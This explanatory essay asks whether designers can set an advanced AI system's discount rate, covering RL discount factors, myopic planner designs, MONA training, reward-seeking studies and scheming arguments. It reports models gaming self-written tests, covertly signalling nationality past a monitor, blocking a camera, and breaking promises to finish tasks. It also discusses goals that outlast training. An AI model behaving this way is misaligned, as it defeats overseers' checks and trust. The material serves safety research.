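# The discount rate of advanced AI systems: whether it can be set, and what determines it

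## What a discount rate is, and what it can mean for an AI system

A discount rate measures how much less an agent values an outcome the later it comes. Someone who turns down £110 next year for £100 today has, on the simplest reading, a discount rate above 10 percent a year. Economists use discount rates to weigh costs and benefits that fall in different years, and psychologists use them to describe impatience in people and animals. Engineers who train AI systems with rewards use a related quantity, the discount factor, which they choose as a setting of the training run. The two terms are easy to confuse because a higher discount factor corresponds to a lower discount rate, and so to more patience.

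It is an open question whether designers can choose an advanced AI system's discount rate and, if they cannot, what determines it. The rate matters because gathering money, computing power or influence usually brings its benefits late, so a system that gave almost no weight to next year would have less reason to start. But some people worry that an impatient system would take whatever it could from anyone weaker while it had the chance.

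### The exponential formula

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the standard formula in 1937. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes how earlier economists had explained patience by a mixture of motives (self-restraint, the wish to leave something to one's children, the uncertainty of life) and how Samuelson combined them all into a single number. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people really behave this way, but economists adopted the formula almost at once, largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest.

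In its continuous form, an outcome that arrives after a delay t gets the weight

e^(−ρt)

where ρ is the discount rate and e is the constant 2.718. Every unit of delay takes the same proportion off whatever value is left. (The yearly version divides by 1 + ρ for each year of delay, and differs only in how often the discount compounds.)

The half-life is the delay at which the weight has fallen to one half, and it equals 0.693/ρ. At a rate of 0.231 a year, the half-life is three years, so an outcome three years away counts half as much as the same outcome now, one six years away counts a quarter as much, and one thirty years away counts about a thousandth as much. Under exponential discounting, exactly half of the total weight on all future time falls before the half-life. An agent with a rate of 0.231 that wanted some condition to hold for as long as possible would therefore care about the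 first three years as much as about all the time after that.

### Reinforcement learning and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent takes an action, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and must then act again in a new situation. The training procedure adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage. Hovering over a dense crowd earns the most reward this minute, but the battery is low, and flying off to recharge may earn more over the whole mission. The agent therefore has to learn from the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, and not from the next reward alone.

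Designers usually weight that sum. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on at successive steps, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which shares its title with Bista's book, works through γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 that the agent reaches in 15 steps is worth 0.86, and in 17 steps 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. The survey gives one other purpose for the factor, which is to keep the sum finite when a task has no end. Neither purpose has much to do with what a designer might want a finished system to care about. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, add that the size of γ affects how stably an agent learns, and that researchers have come to treat it as one more setting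 to tune.

The rate and the factor are the same quantity in different units. If one step lasts Δt, then

γ = e^(−ρΔt), and so ρ = −ln(γ)/Δt.

Training also cuts off the future by dividing behaviour into episodes. An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which training adds up reward before it updates the model, such as one game, one attempt by a robot to cross a room, or one conversation with a chatbot. Rewards after the end of the episode count for nothing, whatever γ is. Where the length of the task is known in advance, designers can set γ to 1, and those who train language models commonly do. In a one-hour episode, a γ of 1 means that rewards in the last minute count as much as rewards in the first, but rewards after the hour still don't count.

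### How far a factor of 0.99 reaches

Practitioners often say that γ = 0.99 gives an "effective horizon" of 100 steps. This number is the sum of the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An agent with this discount factor gives the infinite future the same total weight that an agent without discounting gives to 100 steps.

The horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 for γ = 0.99, is a convention. A reward at step 100 still has about 37 percent of its full weight, and about 37 percent of the total weight lies beyond that step. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* defines the horizon as the number of steps by which half the remaining weight has passed, which is 69 for γ = 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as the number of steps after which the remaining weight falls below a chosen threshold. A threshold of 5 percent gives about 300 steps, and a threshold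 of 1 percent gives about 460. These horizons differ by a factor of more than six, so a quoted horizon should come with its definition.

The length of a step matters far more. A language model writes in tokens, which are fragments of words. If each step is a token, 100 steps make a short paragraph. If each step is one turn of a conversation, 100 steps make a very long conversation. If each step is a day, 100 steps make a little over three months, and a reward one year away has about 2.5 percent of its full weight. The table shows the conversion in both directions.

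| Length of one step | Effective horizon of γ = 0.99 | Factor that matches a rate of 0.231 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.133 seconds | 13 seconds | 0.999999999 |
| 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.9999996 |
| 1 day | 100 days | 0.9994 |
| 1 year | 100 years | 0.79 |

The first row uses the step length of OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) converts steps to seconds in the same way, defining the horizon as the length of a step divided by 1 − γ, and reports a horizon of 180 seconds of play for a factor of 0.9993. When OpenAI's engineers resumed training a skilled agent with longer horizons, it won more often, up to the longest horizon they tried, 6 to 12 minutes.

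A discount per token can't be converted to a single annual rate, because a token has no fixed duration. A model that issues a command and waits a week for the result may go through perhaps a dozen tokens in that week. A per-token discount therefore penalises long-winded text much more than long waits.

### Hyperbolic discounting

Measured choices seldom fit the exponential curve. Fedus and colleagues list evidence from humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons that fits a hyperbola better:

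V = A/(1 + kD)

Here V is the present value of an amount A that arrives after a delay D, and k sets how steep the discounting is. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a human benchmark of k ≈ 0.013, from a standard questionnaire that counts delay in days. At that k, a reward loses half its value when it is delayed by about 77 days. It falls to a quarter of its value at 231 days, compared with 154 days for an exponential discounter with the same half-life. At a delay of one year, the reward keeps 17 percent of its value under hyperbolic discounting and under 4 percent under exponential discounting.

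The rate of a hyperbolic discounter therefore depends on the delay. At delay D it equals k/(1 + kD), which starts at k and falls towards zero. This decline lets the agent reverse its ranking of two rewards as they draw near. The weights also add up to infinity, so there is no date by which half of the total weight has fallen. Of the two forms, only the exponential one allows an AI system's rate to be specified with one number.

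### Three reasons to discount

An agent can prefer the earlier of two outcomes for different reasons. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" only for a preference for sooner over later as such. Someone with a pure time preference would choose the earlier of two equally certain, equally enjoyable meals simply because it is earlier.

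Another reason to discount is that the agent, or the reward it was promised, may cease to exist before the reward arrives. The hazard rate is the chance of this happening per unit of time. If it is a known constant λ, the chance of surviving to collect a reward after a delay t is e^(−λt), which is the exponential formula again with λ in place of ρ. An engineer can therefore read γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. Fedus and colleagues also describe a 1998 result of Sozou's for an agent that does not know the hazard rate. If the agent's guesses about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, averaging the survival curves over those guesses gives 1/(1 + kt), the hyperbola. This is because an agent still alive after a long time has probably been living somewhere safe, so the extra risk of one more day looks smaller the further off that day is.

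A response to risk is easy to mistake for impatience. John Rae, the Scottish economist who founded the subject in 1834, observed that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals" and that the same people live economically once they move somewhere healthy. In an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma that Frederick and colleagues describe, 82 percent of respondents preferred 100 florins now to 110 in a month. When the experimenters gave each payment a 50 percent chance of being made, only 39 percent chose the earlier one. Many respondents seem to have preferred the immediate payment because it was certain.

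The remaining reason to discount is that resources held now can earn a return. If money earns 7 percent, $100 today is worth more than $106 next year, even to someone with no pure time preference and no fear of default, because that person can invest the $100 and have $107. This reason applies to resources, not to outcomes themselves. An agent that discounts only because of returns wants to acquire resources early but may wait a very long time before spending any, while an agent with strong pure time preference wants to spend them at once.

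Governments sometimes publish the components of their discount rates. The British Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* builds its annual rate of 3.5 percent from 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1.0 percent for catastrophic risk and 2.0 percent for a wealth effect. The wealth effect is included because people who will be richer later gain less from each extra pound. It differs from a return on investment, though both tend to accompany economic growth. *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* notes that health gets a rate of only 1.5 percent, which covers time preference and catastrophic risk, on the argument that the wealth effect is not relevant to health.

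Separating the reasons for discounting also matters for an AI system, because they respond to different changes. Protecting a system from shutdown or replacement should shrink any part of its discounting that came from hazard. Removing its chances to invest would eliminate the part that came from returns. Neither change would affect its pure time preference.

### Four things that people call an AI's discount rate

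The most concrete candidate is the discount factor in the training objective, which developers know exactly because it is a number in a configuration file. It describes how the training procedure adds up rewards. Whether the trained model itself has anything like it is an empirical question.

A planner's horizon is how far ahead it works out the consequences of its actions. A chess program that searches ten moves deep leaves out the eleventh because it never computes it, however much value it places on winning later. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also covers the case where an agent places no value on anything after a fixed date. The program and the agent may behave alike, but more computing power would let the program search further ahead without changing what the agent values.

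Such numbers can differ widely within one system, as they did in OpenAI Five. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a discount factor of 1 − 1/6300, which is a horizon of about 14 minutes of play by OpenAI's formula. Games lasted 40 minutes on average. The training procedure traced errors back through only 16 steps at a time, or 2.1 seconds, yet the agent learned to play hour-long games. Anyone who inferred its patience from the 2.1 seconds would have greatly underestimated it.

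A system's own time preference is how it trades earlier outcomes against later ones, whatever objective its developers used. This is the sense of "discount rate" that matters for how an advanced system would behave, but nobody can observe that preference directly. This sense also assumes that the system has reasonably stable preferences, which present models may not have.

Researchers can fit a discount rate to a system's answers. They offer it a series of choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, then find the value of ρ or k that best reproduces its choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues fitted language models this way and got k below 0.005, several times lower than the human benchmark, but they also found that the preference was unstable across contexts. In people, too, the fitted rate depends on the questions as well as the subject. Frederick and Read asked what sum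 in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, and the median answer was $10,000, a rate of about 15 percent a year. When they asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median answer was $50, a rate of about 2 percent.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models that often comes up in discussions of discount rates but measures something else. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is expected to complete 50% of the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it as a measure of task difficulty, not of how long the model spends on the task; AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A long time horizon is evidence of ability, but not of how a model weighs this year against next, because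 a highly capable system could be indifferent to everything after its current task and a less capable one could be very patient.

People disagree about what fixes an advanced system's discount rate partly because they mean different things by the term. One view is that designers set the rate, by writing it into the objective or by training for it. Another is that training does not pass its own discount factor on to the model, so a system trained on short episodes could still come to care about the distant future. Others expect customer demand for useful long-term work, competition between systems and the tendency of some dispositions to outlast others to decide the rate, whatever designers intend. Still others think there is no single rate to set. Frederick and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about people, who may smoke heavily and still carefully study the returns on their retirement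 plans.

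## The case that designers can set the rate

The case is simplest for systems that choose actions by planning. Such a system predicts the results of each possible plan, scores them against a written objective, and takes the first step of the best plan. The discount rate is a number in the objective, so whoever writes the objective chooses the rate. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to 10, and the planner will then reject most plans that give up reward now for gains that arrive much more than 10 steps later.

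### Planners with a short horizon

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a planner with a hard limit on how far ahead it looks. The agent learns a model of its surroundings from experience. At each step it uses the model to build a "planning world", which starts from the present situation and ends after N steps. The agent finds the plan that earns the most reward there, takes the plan's first action in the real world, and builds a new planning world from the resulting situation. The planning world's ending is deliberately unrealistic, since the real world continues after N steps and the agent will still be acting in it.

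Suppose that a step is an hour and N is 24. A project that reduces reward today and increases it in three days looks like a pure loss to the agent, so the agent never starts it, however large the later reward. A high discount rate doesn't rule out distant rewards completely. With a half-life of one day, a reward thirty days away keeps about a billionth of its value, but an agent that could foresee a large enough reward would still pursue it.

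Holtman gives three reasons to want an agent like this. It never develops new abilities that would become useful only after N steps, so the people overseeing it have less to watch for. Mistakes in its reward function about the distant future do no immediate harm. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness. The second advantage has a drawback, though, because the agent also ignores correct instructions about the distant future and would accept any amount of damage that shows up at step N + 1.

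An agent's discount rate is part of what it wants, in the same way as the reward, so the agent would have reason to keep it. If it made itself more patient, it would start giving up results now for later results that are worth less by its present standards. A common objection is that a clever enough agent would notice how much long-run reward it loses by having a short horizon, and would remove the limit. The reply is that the agent isn't trying to raise its long-run reward.

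Holtman makes a related argument about a different design, an agent whose planning world leaves out the effect of its off switch. He argues that expecting this agent to eventually disable the switch to get more reward confuses two agents. Only the agent inside the planning world has the reward function, and in that world pressing the switch does nothing. The agent in the real world carries out the resulting policy. One could describe this second agent as having its own reward function, which gives 1 for doing exactly what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and under that function leaving the switch alone is rational.

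In that form the argument proves little, because any behaviour is rational under some reward function, but it does show that a short-sighted agent need not be in conflict with itself. Holtman also accepts that such an agent might damage its safeguards for other reasons, such as an error in its learned model or a random exploratory action, and that no technique can reduce those risks to zero. Whether an agent that can rewrite itself would keep its discount rate depends partly on the shape of the discount curve, which a later section covers.

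### The boxed myopic agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a "boxed myopic" agent whose objective and physical surroundings both set its horizon. The agent counts all rewards within the current episode equally and gives no weight to later ones. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step scores 0.

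The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until the episode is over. By then the agent already has every reward it was trying to get. Money or influence outside the room can't increase those rewards, so the agent has no reason to seek them, even if it knows exactly how.

This works only if the agent understands its situation correctly. As it learns how the world works, its experience will fit two theories equally well. Its reward could be the number the operator types or the number in the computer's memory. An agent that held the second theory might trick the operator, who would then leave the room and start something that tampers with the memory. Cohen and colleagues therefore bias the agent's starting beliefs against theories that need a lot of memory to simulate events during an episode. They assume that a theory that tracks both the room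 and the outside world will need more memory than one that tracks the room alone. Under that assumption, they prove that a large enough penalty on memory use makes the agent very likely to settle eventually on a harmless theory. Their empirical support for the assumption is modest. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment.

Nobody could build this agent, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside a great many rival versions of it. Cohen and colleagues call it "not remotely tractable". The safety result also holds only in the limit, after an unspecified amount of learning. The agent would still have a reason to give the operator a convincing wrong answer, though Cohen and colleagues regard that as a fault people can correct by trial and error. The design does show that high intelligence and indifference to outside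 power are compatible, at least on paper. It also shows that a cutoff in the objective may need support from the agent's surroundings and beliefs.

### Withholding credit in training

Developers shape language models by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than by writing an objective for them to plan towards. A designer who wants a short-sighted model therefore has to make it so through training. The obvious method is to score each action only on what happens within a short time limit.

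*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, introduced this method to prevent reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the designers would not want. The paper focuses on hacks that need several steps, such as weakening a test and then passing it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the first action of an episode gets credit for the whole discounted return, so an action that earns nothing itself can still gain from what it makes possible later. Under MONA, the same action gets credit for

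r₀ + a₀

where r₀ is its immediate reward and a₀ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Setting γ to 0 would remove the later rewards, but it would also remove any reason to prepare for later steps, and the approval term puts that reason back.

The procedure changes ordinary training very little. The model attempts a whole task, and the software records each step and treats it as a complete episode. Each step gets its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, and the usual training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model, and can take as long as it needs to judge each step. Farquhar and colleagues even suggest using prediction markets and whole research projects. But the overseer must not use what actually happened after the action, because later rewards would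 then influence the training of earlier steps.

#### Writing tests and then passing them

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The solution's score was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, less a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues told the model that it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for training to improve it. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

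After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training it tended to submit programs that returned a constant. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests that another Gemini model had generated for the dataset. For the sorting problem, the MONA model submitted a program that sorted the list. Its measured score was lower, but it did better on the thorough tests.

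Both models got the same scores for the same behaviour. The only difference was that, under ordinary training, an easy pass at the second step made weak tests at the first step more likely.

#### Hiding an applicant's nationality

In the second experiment, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It first summarised each application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and their nationality every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that relied on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used nationality could reach 1.

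Ordinary training took the model above 0.4 even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to signal nationality through tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used that tone to make its decision. When the researchers swapped only the nationality on an application, the model's reward fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score.

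#### Blocking a camera

The third experiment was a small computer game on a four-by-four grid. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, but the agent could block the camera's view with a box and get both boxes in. The game was simple enough for Farquhar and colleagues to try every horizon from 1 to 50 steps. With a horizon of 1 and good approval, the agent did the task as intended. With longer horizons, it blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. A poor overseer therefore gives the designer a reason to choose a longer, more dangerous horizon.

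Farquhar and colleagues also ran the game with a neural network. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the data that DeepMind released. After ordinary training, the network blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of games and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. After MONA, it blocked the camera in none and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues started from a network that always cheated, and MONA trained the cheating out of it, so the method does more than keep a model from discovering the trick.

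### What the method costs and where it fails

MONA gives up reward almost by definition, since it doesn't train for total reward. In the loan experiment, nobody wanted the model to have the reward it gave up, but in other tasks the lost reward would be worth having. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who could not see the point of that move would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval is perfect, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval is based on that expert's way of playing. So the overseer's foresight largely determines how good the agent can get.

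Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow, not for systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes a similar position. It says myopic training avoids encouraging elaborate plans to exploit a badly specified reward, but a naive version might produce agents "incapable of long-term planning", which would rule out many uses. It recommends approval as the remedy, on the grounds that human developers can often recognise a useful test they would never have thought of writing. It also says that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval, and that only more experiments can show whether the method is competitive.

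How the overseer arrives at the approval matters a great deal. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the task from each summary and used its result as the approval. The hidden signalling came back, because summaries that leaked nationality led the frozen model to better-scoring decisions. The training was as myopic as before, but the approval now depended on the summary's later consequences.

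The only 2026 extension to report here is a small one by Heath. He replaced the perfect approval in the camera game with simple classifiers trained to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. He trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. The result is better evidence of how hard it is to build a good overseer than of whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect one.

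A short horizon also doesn't prevent hacks that need only a single action. In the coding experiment, a model could still write a program that recognises each expected test and prints the right answer. Designers have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and with a very capable system that may be very small.

Even for longer hacks, Farquhar and colleagues offer no guarantee. A designer can't tell from the horizon alone how safe or capable an agent will be, and looking further ahead can even lead to less reward. In their example, an agent chooses once between two paths. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and ends with a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path, which is better over two steps, and ends with −91. The more short-sighted agent does better by luck. Similar luck could lead an agent to complete a long hack, if the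 first step happened to earn a high immediate reward and brought the agent close enough to the end to finish. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than an agent searching for hacks, and that seems right, since few elaborate schemes would come together by accident.

MONA is good evidence that designers can control which consequences training rewards, but weaker evidence that they can set a model's own time preference. The training discount factor in these experiments was 0, though the aim was for the model to act sensibly over a long task by relying on the overseer's foresight. An overseer who cares about the next decade will approve different plans from one who cares about the next week, so in practice the designer sets the rate by choosing the overseer and the instructions. This works if the model adopts the overseer's priorities, but it may instead learn another goal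 that earns the same approval, as the next section explains.

### Which rate to choose

If designers can set the rate, they have to decide what it should be. The argument for zero is moral, since it is hard to see why a family's clean water should matter less merely because the family gets it a year later. Small rates also compound into large differences. At 5 percent a year, one life today outweighs more than 130 lives a century from now. A system with a rate of zero would still take account of risk and returns on investment, which are reasons to prefer some plans over others even when future welfare matters as much as present welfare.

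A discount rate of zero has practical drawbacks. The sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite, and the system cannot compare two such futures without another rule. And because the future is so much longer than the present, almost all of the system's possible reward may lie far ahead, which gives it a reason to gather resources now.

The user's own rate is another natural choice for an assistant, which acts on the user's behalf, but people don't have one that a designer could simply copy. Frederick and Read found that the rate people's answers imply depends heavily on which way round the researcher asks the question. A system that copied people's choices closely would also copy their tendency to change their minds as a reward gets closer.

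Official rates are better defined, but a designer would first have to separate their components. Most of the British Treasury's 3.5 percent covers catastrophic risk and rising wealth. A capable system would estimate both for itself, so including them in its discount rate would count them twice. That leaves the 0.5 percent for pure time preference, which gives a half-life of about 139 years, compared with about 20 years at the full 3.5 percent.

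For many tasks, the system may not need a general discount rate. Someone who asks for help with a pension has already indicated which years matter, and the system can plan for those years because the task requires it.

The remaining option is a discount rate far higher than anyone would defend as a view about how much the future matters. The purpose is safety. People keep the long-term decisions and give the system only short-term ones. Holtman's planner and the boxed agent are extreme versions, with a cutoff in place of a rate. The usual objection is that a system that gives no weight to anything beyond next year would readily do something today that ruins the year after. Part of the answer is that people care now about what will happen to them later, so a system that optimizes for its users' approval this week can't propose a plan that they can see will ruin them in two years. But this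 protects people only against harms they can foresee, which is also MONA's weakness.

The law could also require a short horizon. In *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, first author of the boxed-agent paper, and several co-authors proposed restricting long-term planning agents. Such a rule is easiest to apply to a system like Holtman's, where an inspector could find N in the design. For a trained language model, an inspector could check how far ahead training counted rewards, but would need another way to find out how far ahead the model plans.

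## The case that training does not pass on its own discount factor

Training changes a model according to what the model did and how well it scored. Goals that produce the same high-scoring actions are therefore compatible with the same training, even if they weigh next year's outcomes very differently. On this view, the designers' discount factor controls which behaviour training reinforces but does not settle the model's own time preference.

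### Learned objectives

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of optimizer. The training procedure is the base optimizer, which searches through possible settings of a neural network for ones that score well. The resulting network usually isn't an optimizer itself. A network that labels photographs, for example, doesn't generally search for anything. But training could also produce a network that runs its own search for actions that serve some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and treat its objective as an open question. The discount factor belongs to the base optimizer, and nothing guarantees that a mesa-optimizer's objective includes the same factor, or any factor at all.

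Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents will not generally come to value reward above all else. In his view, reward strengthens whatever led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's processing at that moment is probably about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens its habits of spotting rubbish, picking it up and dropping it in. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no reason to press the button, because doing so would make it care about buttons and it would then put away less rubbish.

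Turner's argument also applies to discounting, though the essay isn't about it. With γ = 0.99, a reward counts 37 percent as much towards reinforcing an action 100 steps earlier as towards reinforcing the action that immediately produced it. This affects how quickly the robot learns useful early moves, but it doesn't follow that the robot will care 37 percent as much about a tidy room if the room becomes tidy 100 steps later.

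Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want reward. It selects just as strongly for agents that want something else that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that wants red objects does as well as one that wants reward. He also points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who mainly want to reproduce.

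Turner's argument is about methods that adjust an agent's actions directly, though he thinks the main lessons apply more widely. The online forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is clearly right about systems like Holtman's planner, which chooses actions by their predicted reward.

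Recent evidence also suggests that language models can learn to pursue what gets rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set implied the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. For a version from late in the run, the copy taught that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the copy taught that the grader rewards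 honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

These results count against the idea that trained models rarely aim at reward, but they don't establish the models' time preference. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some later aim, such as by avoiding modification. Both kinds of model follow the grader when there is one. A model that cares only about the present task could therefore produce the same results as one with plans for the next decade.

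### Two rates that an hour of training cannot separate

Suppose every training episode lasts an hour. An agent with a discount rate of 1 percent a year, compounded continuously, gives a reward at the end of the hour 99.9999 percent of its full weight, and an agent with a rate of 50 percent a year gives it 99.994 percent. For a reward ten years away, though, the weights are 90 percent and less than 1 percent.

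Within the hour, the two agents make different choices only when waiting until the end increases the reward by between 0.0001 and 0.006 percent. A task that scores 1 for success and 0 for failure never includes such a choice. Even if some task did, noise in the scores would hide the difference. If a model succeeds at half of its attempts, its average success rate over a million attempts has a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, about nine times the gap between the two agents.

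Longer episodes would make the rates easier to tell apart:

| Length of episode | Weight at the end, 1% a year | Weight at the end, 50% a year | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.999999 | 0.99994 | 0.006 |
| 1 day | 0.99997 | 0.9986 | 0.13 |
| 30 days | 0.999 | 0.960 | 3.9 |
| 1 year | 0.990 | 0.607 | 38 |

Hour-long training can still rule out extreme impatience. An agent with a half-life of ten minutes would give a reward at the end of the hour only 1/64 of its full weight. It would keep taking small early rewards over large late ones, and training would correct it. But an agent with a half-life of a week would discount the same reward by only 0.4 percent and could easily go uncorrected. Training on short episodes therefore sets a very high upper limit on the discount rate and no lower limit.

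The example covers only choices whose results all arrive within the hour. Both agents place more than 99.99 percent of their total weight on the time after that hour. If either saw a chance to trade reward now for something better next month, it might do so, and training would then penalise it for the lost reward. Whether long-term goals survive training depends heavily on how often this happens.

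### How a goal could come to outlast the episode

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model would need a beyond-episode goal, a goal about outcomes that come too late to count toward the training reward. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period in which an action's consequences can influence updates to the model. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no episode can last more than six months, because no update can depend on later events.

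An episode in this sense may be longer than the unit a developer has in mind. When a language model first learns to predict the next token of a text, the episode is the whole passage rather than a single token. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that the model's processing of one token also feeds into its predictions of later ones, so training improves its accuracy over the whole passage.

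Carlsmith describes three ways a model could acquire a beyond-episode goal. In one, the model acquires the goal before it understands that it is in training. If developers reward it for collecting gold coins within ten minutes, it might learn to want gold coins without any time limit. This goal would score just as well as the intended one if the model didn't know that anything came after the ten minutes. In another, the model already understands its training when it acquires the goal. For example, a model that does scientific research might gradually become curious about the whole universe, and only afterwards realise that pleasing its trainers would help it to learn more.

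In the remaining case, training extends a goal's time horizon because the model scores better with the longer-term version. Suppose a model wants to satisfy its curiosity within the episode, and this distracts it from its work. If it instead wanted to satisfy its curiosity over many years, it would have a reason to do what its trainers reward, so that they don't change its goal. Its score would rise, and training would reinforce the long-term goal even though no reward depended on the distant future.

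It isn't clear that training could give a model long-term goals, because it changes the model in small steps and each step has to improve the score. Making the model's curiosity extend slightly further into the future probably wouldn't give it a reason to please its trainers. Carlsmith compares this to adjusting a few synapses in a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, to try to make him care about the far future. But he doesn't rule out that training could produce such goals, because similar intuitions about the evolution of eyes turned out to be wrong.

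There are several reasons to expect models to learn goals that extend beyond the training episode. Goals don't usually come with time limits. A model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn to want the problem solved, and it would still want that in the sixth minute. A model may also measure time in steps rather than by the clock. If it learns that it has 100 clicks to finish a task, those clicks could take a minute in training and a month in real use. For language models, even the number of steps varies. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that an episode ends when the model produces a marker that closes its response, so the model's own behaviour determines how long the episode lasts. Finally, a model that starts with a jumble of habits might reflect on them and settle on a long-term goal, as some people do. Carlsmith is wary of this last argument,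 since many people who work on AI safety care about the very distant future themselves and may overestimate how natural that is.

The main reason not to expect long-term goals is that training never directly rewards them and penalises them whenever they lower the model's score. If the maths model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging people to solve the problem within the next century, it would get a low score. Developers can also test for long-term goals by offering the coin collector fewer coins now in return for more after the episode, and penalising it if it accepts. This works best before the model understands its training, because afterwards a model that wants coins for all time might recognise the test and refuse the offer. A goal may also have nothing to do with later consequences. A model might want its answer to be honest and not care what happens afterwards.

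The penalty for lost reward is probably effective against long-term goals that often affect behaviour during training, but it does little against those that affect behaviour only when the model has an opportunity that training never offered.

### What could still favour one rate

Even if two discount rates earn the same reward, training might still select between them, for example by favouring simpler goals among those that score equally well. A goal without a time limit is arguably simpler than one with a limit, which would favour a discount rate of zero. But simplicity can hardly explain why a model would end up with a rate of 1 percent rather than 50 percent. Carlsmith similarly doubts that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month".

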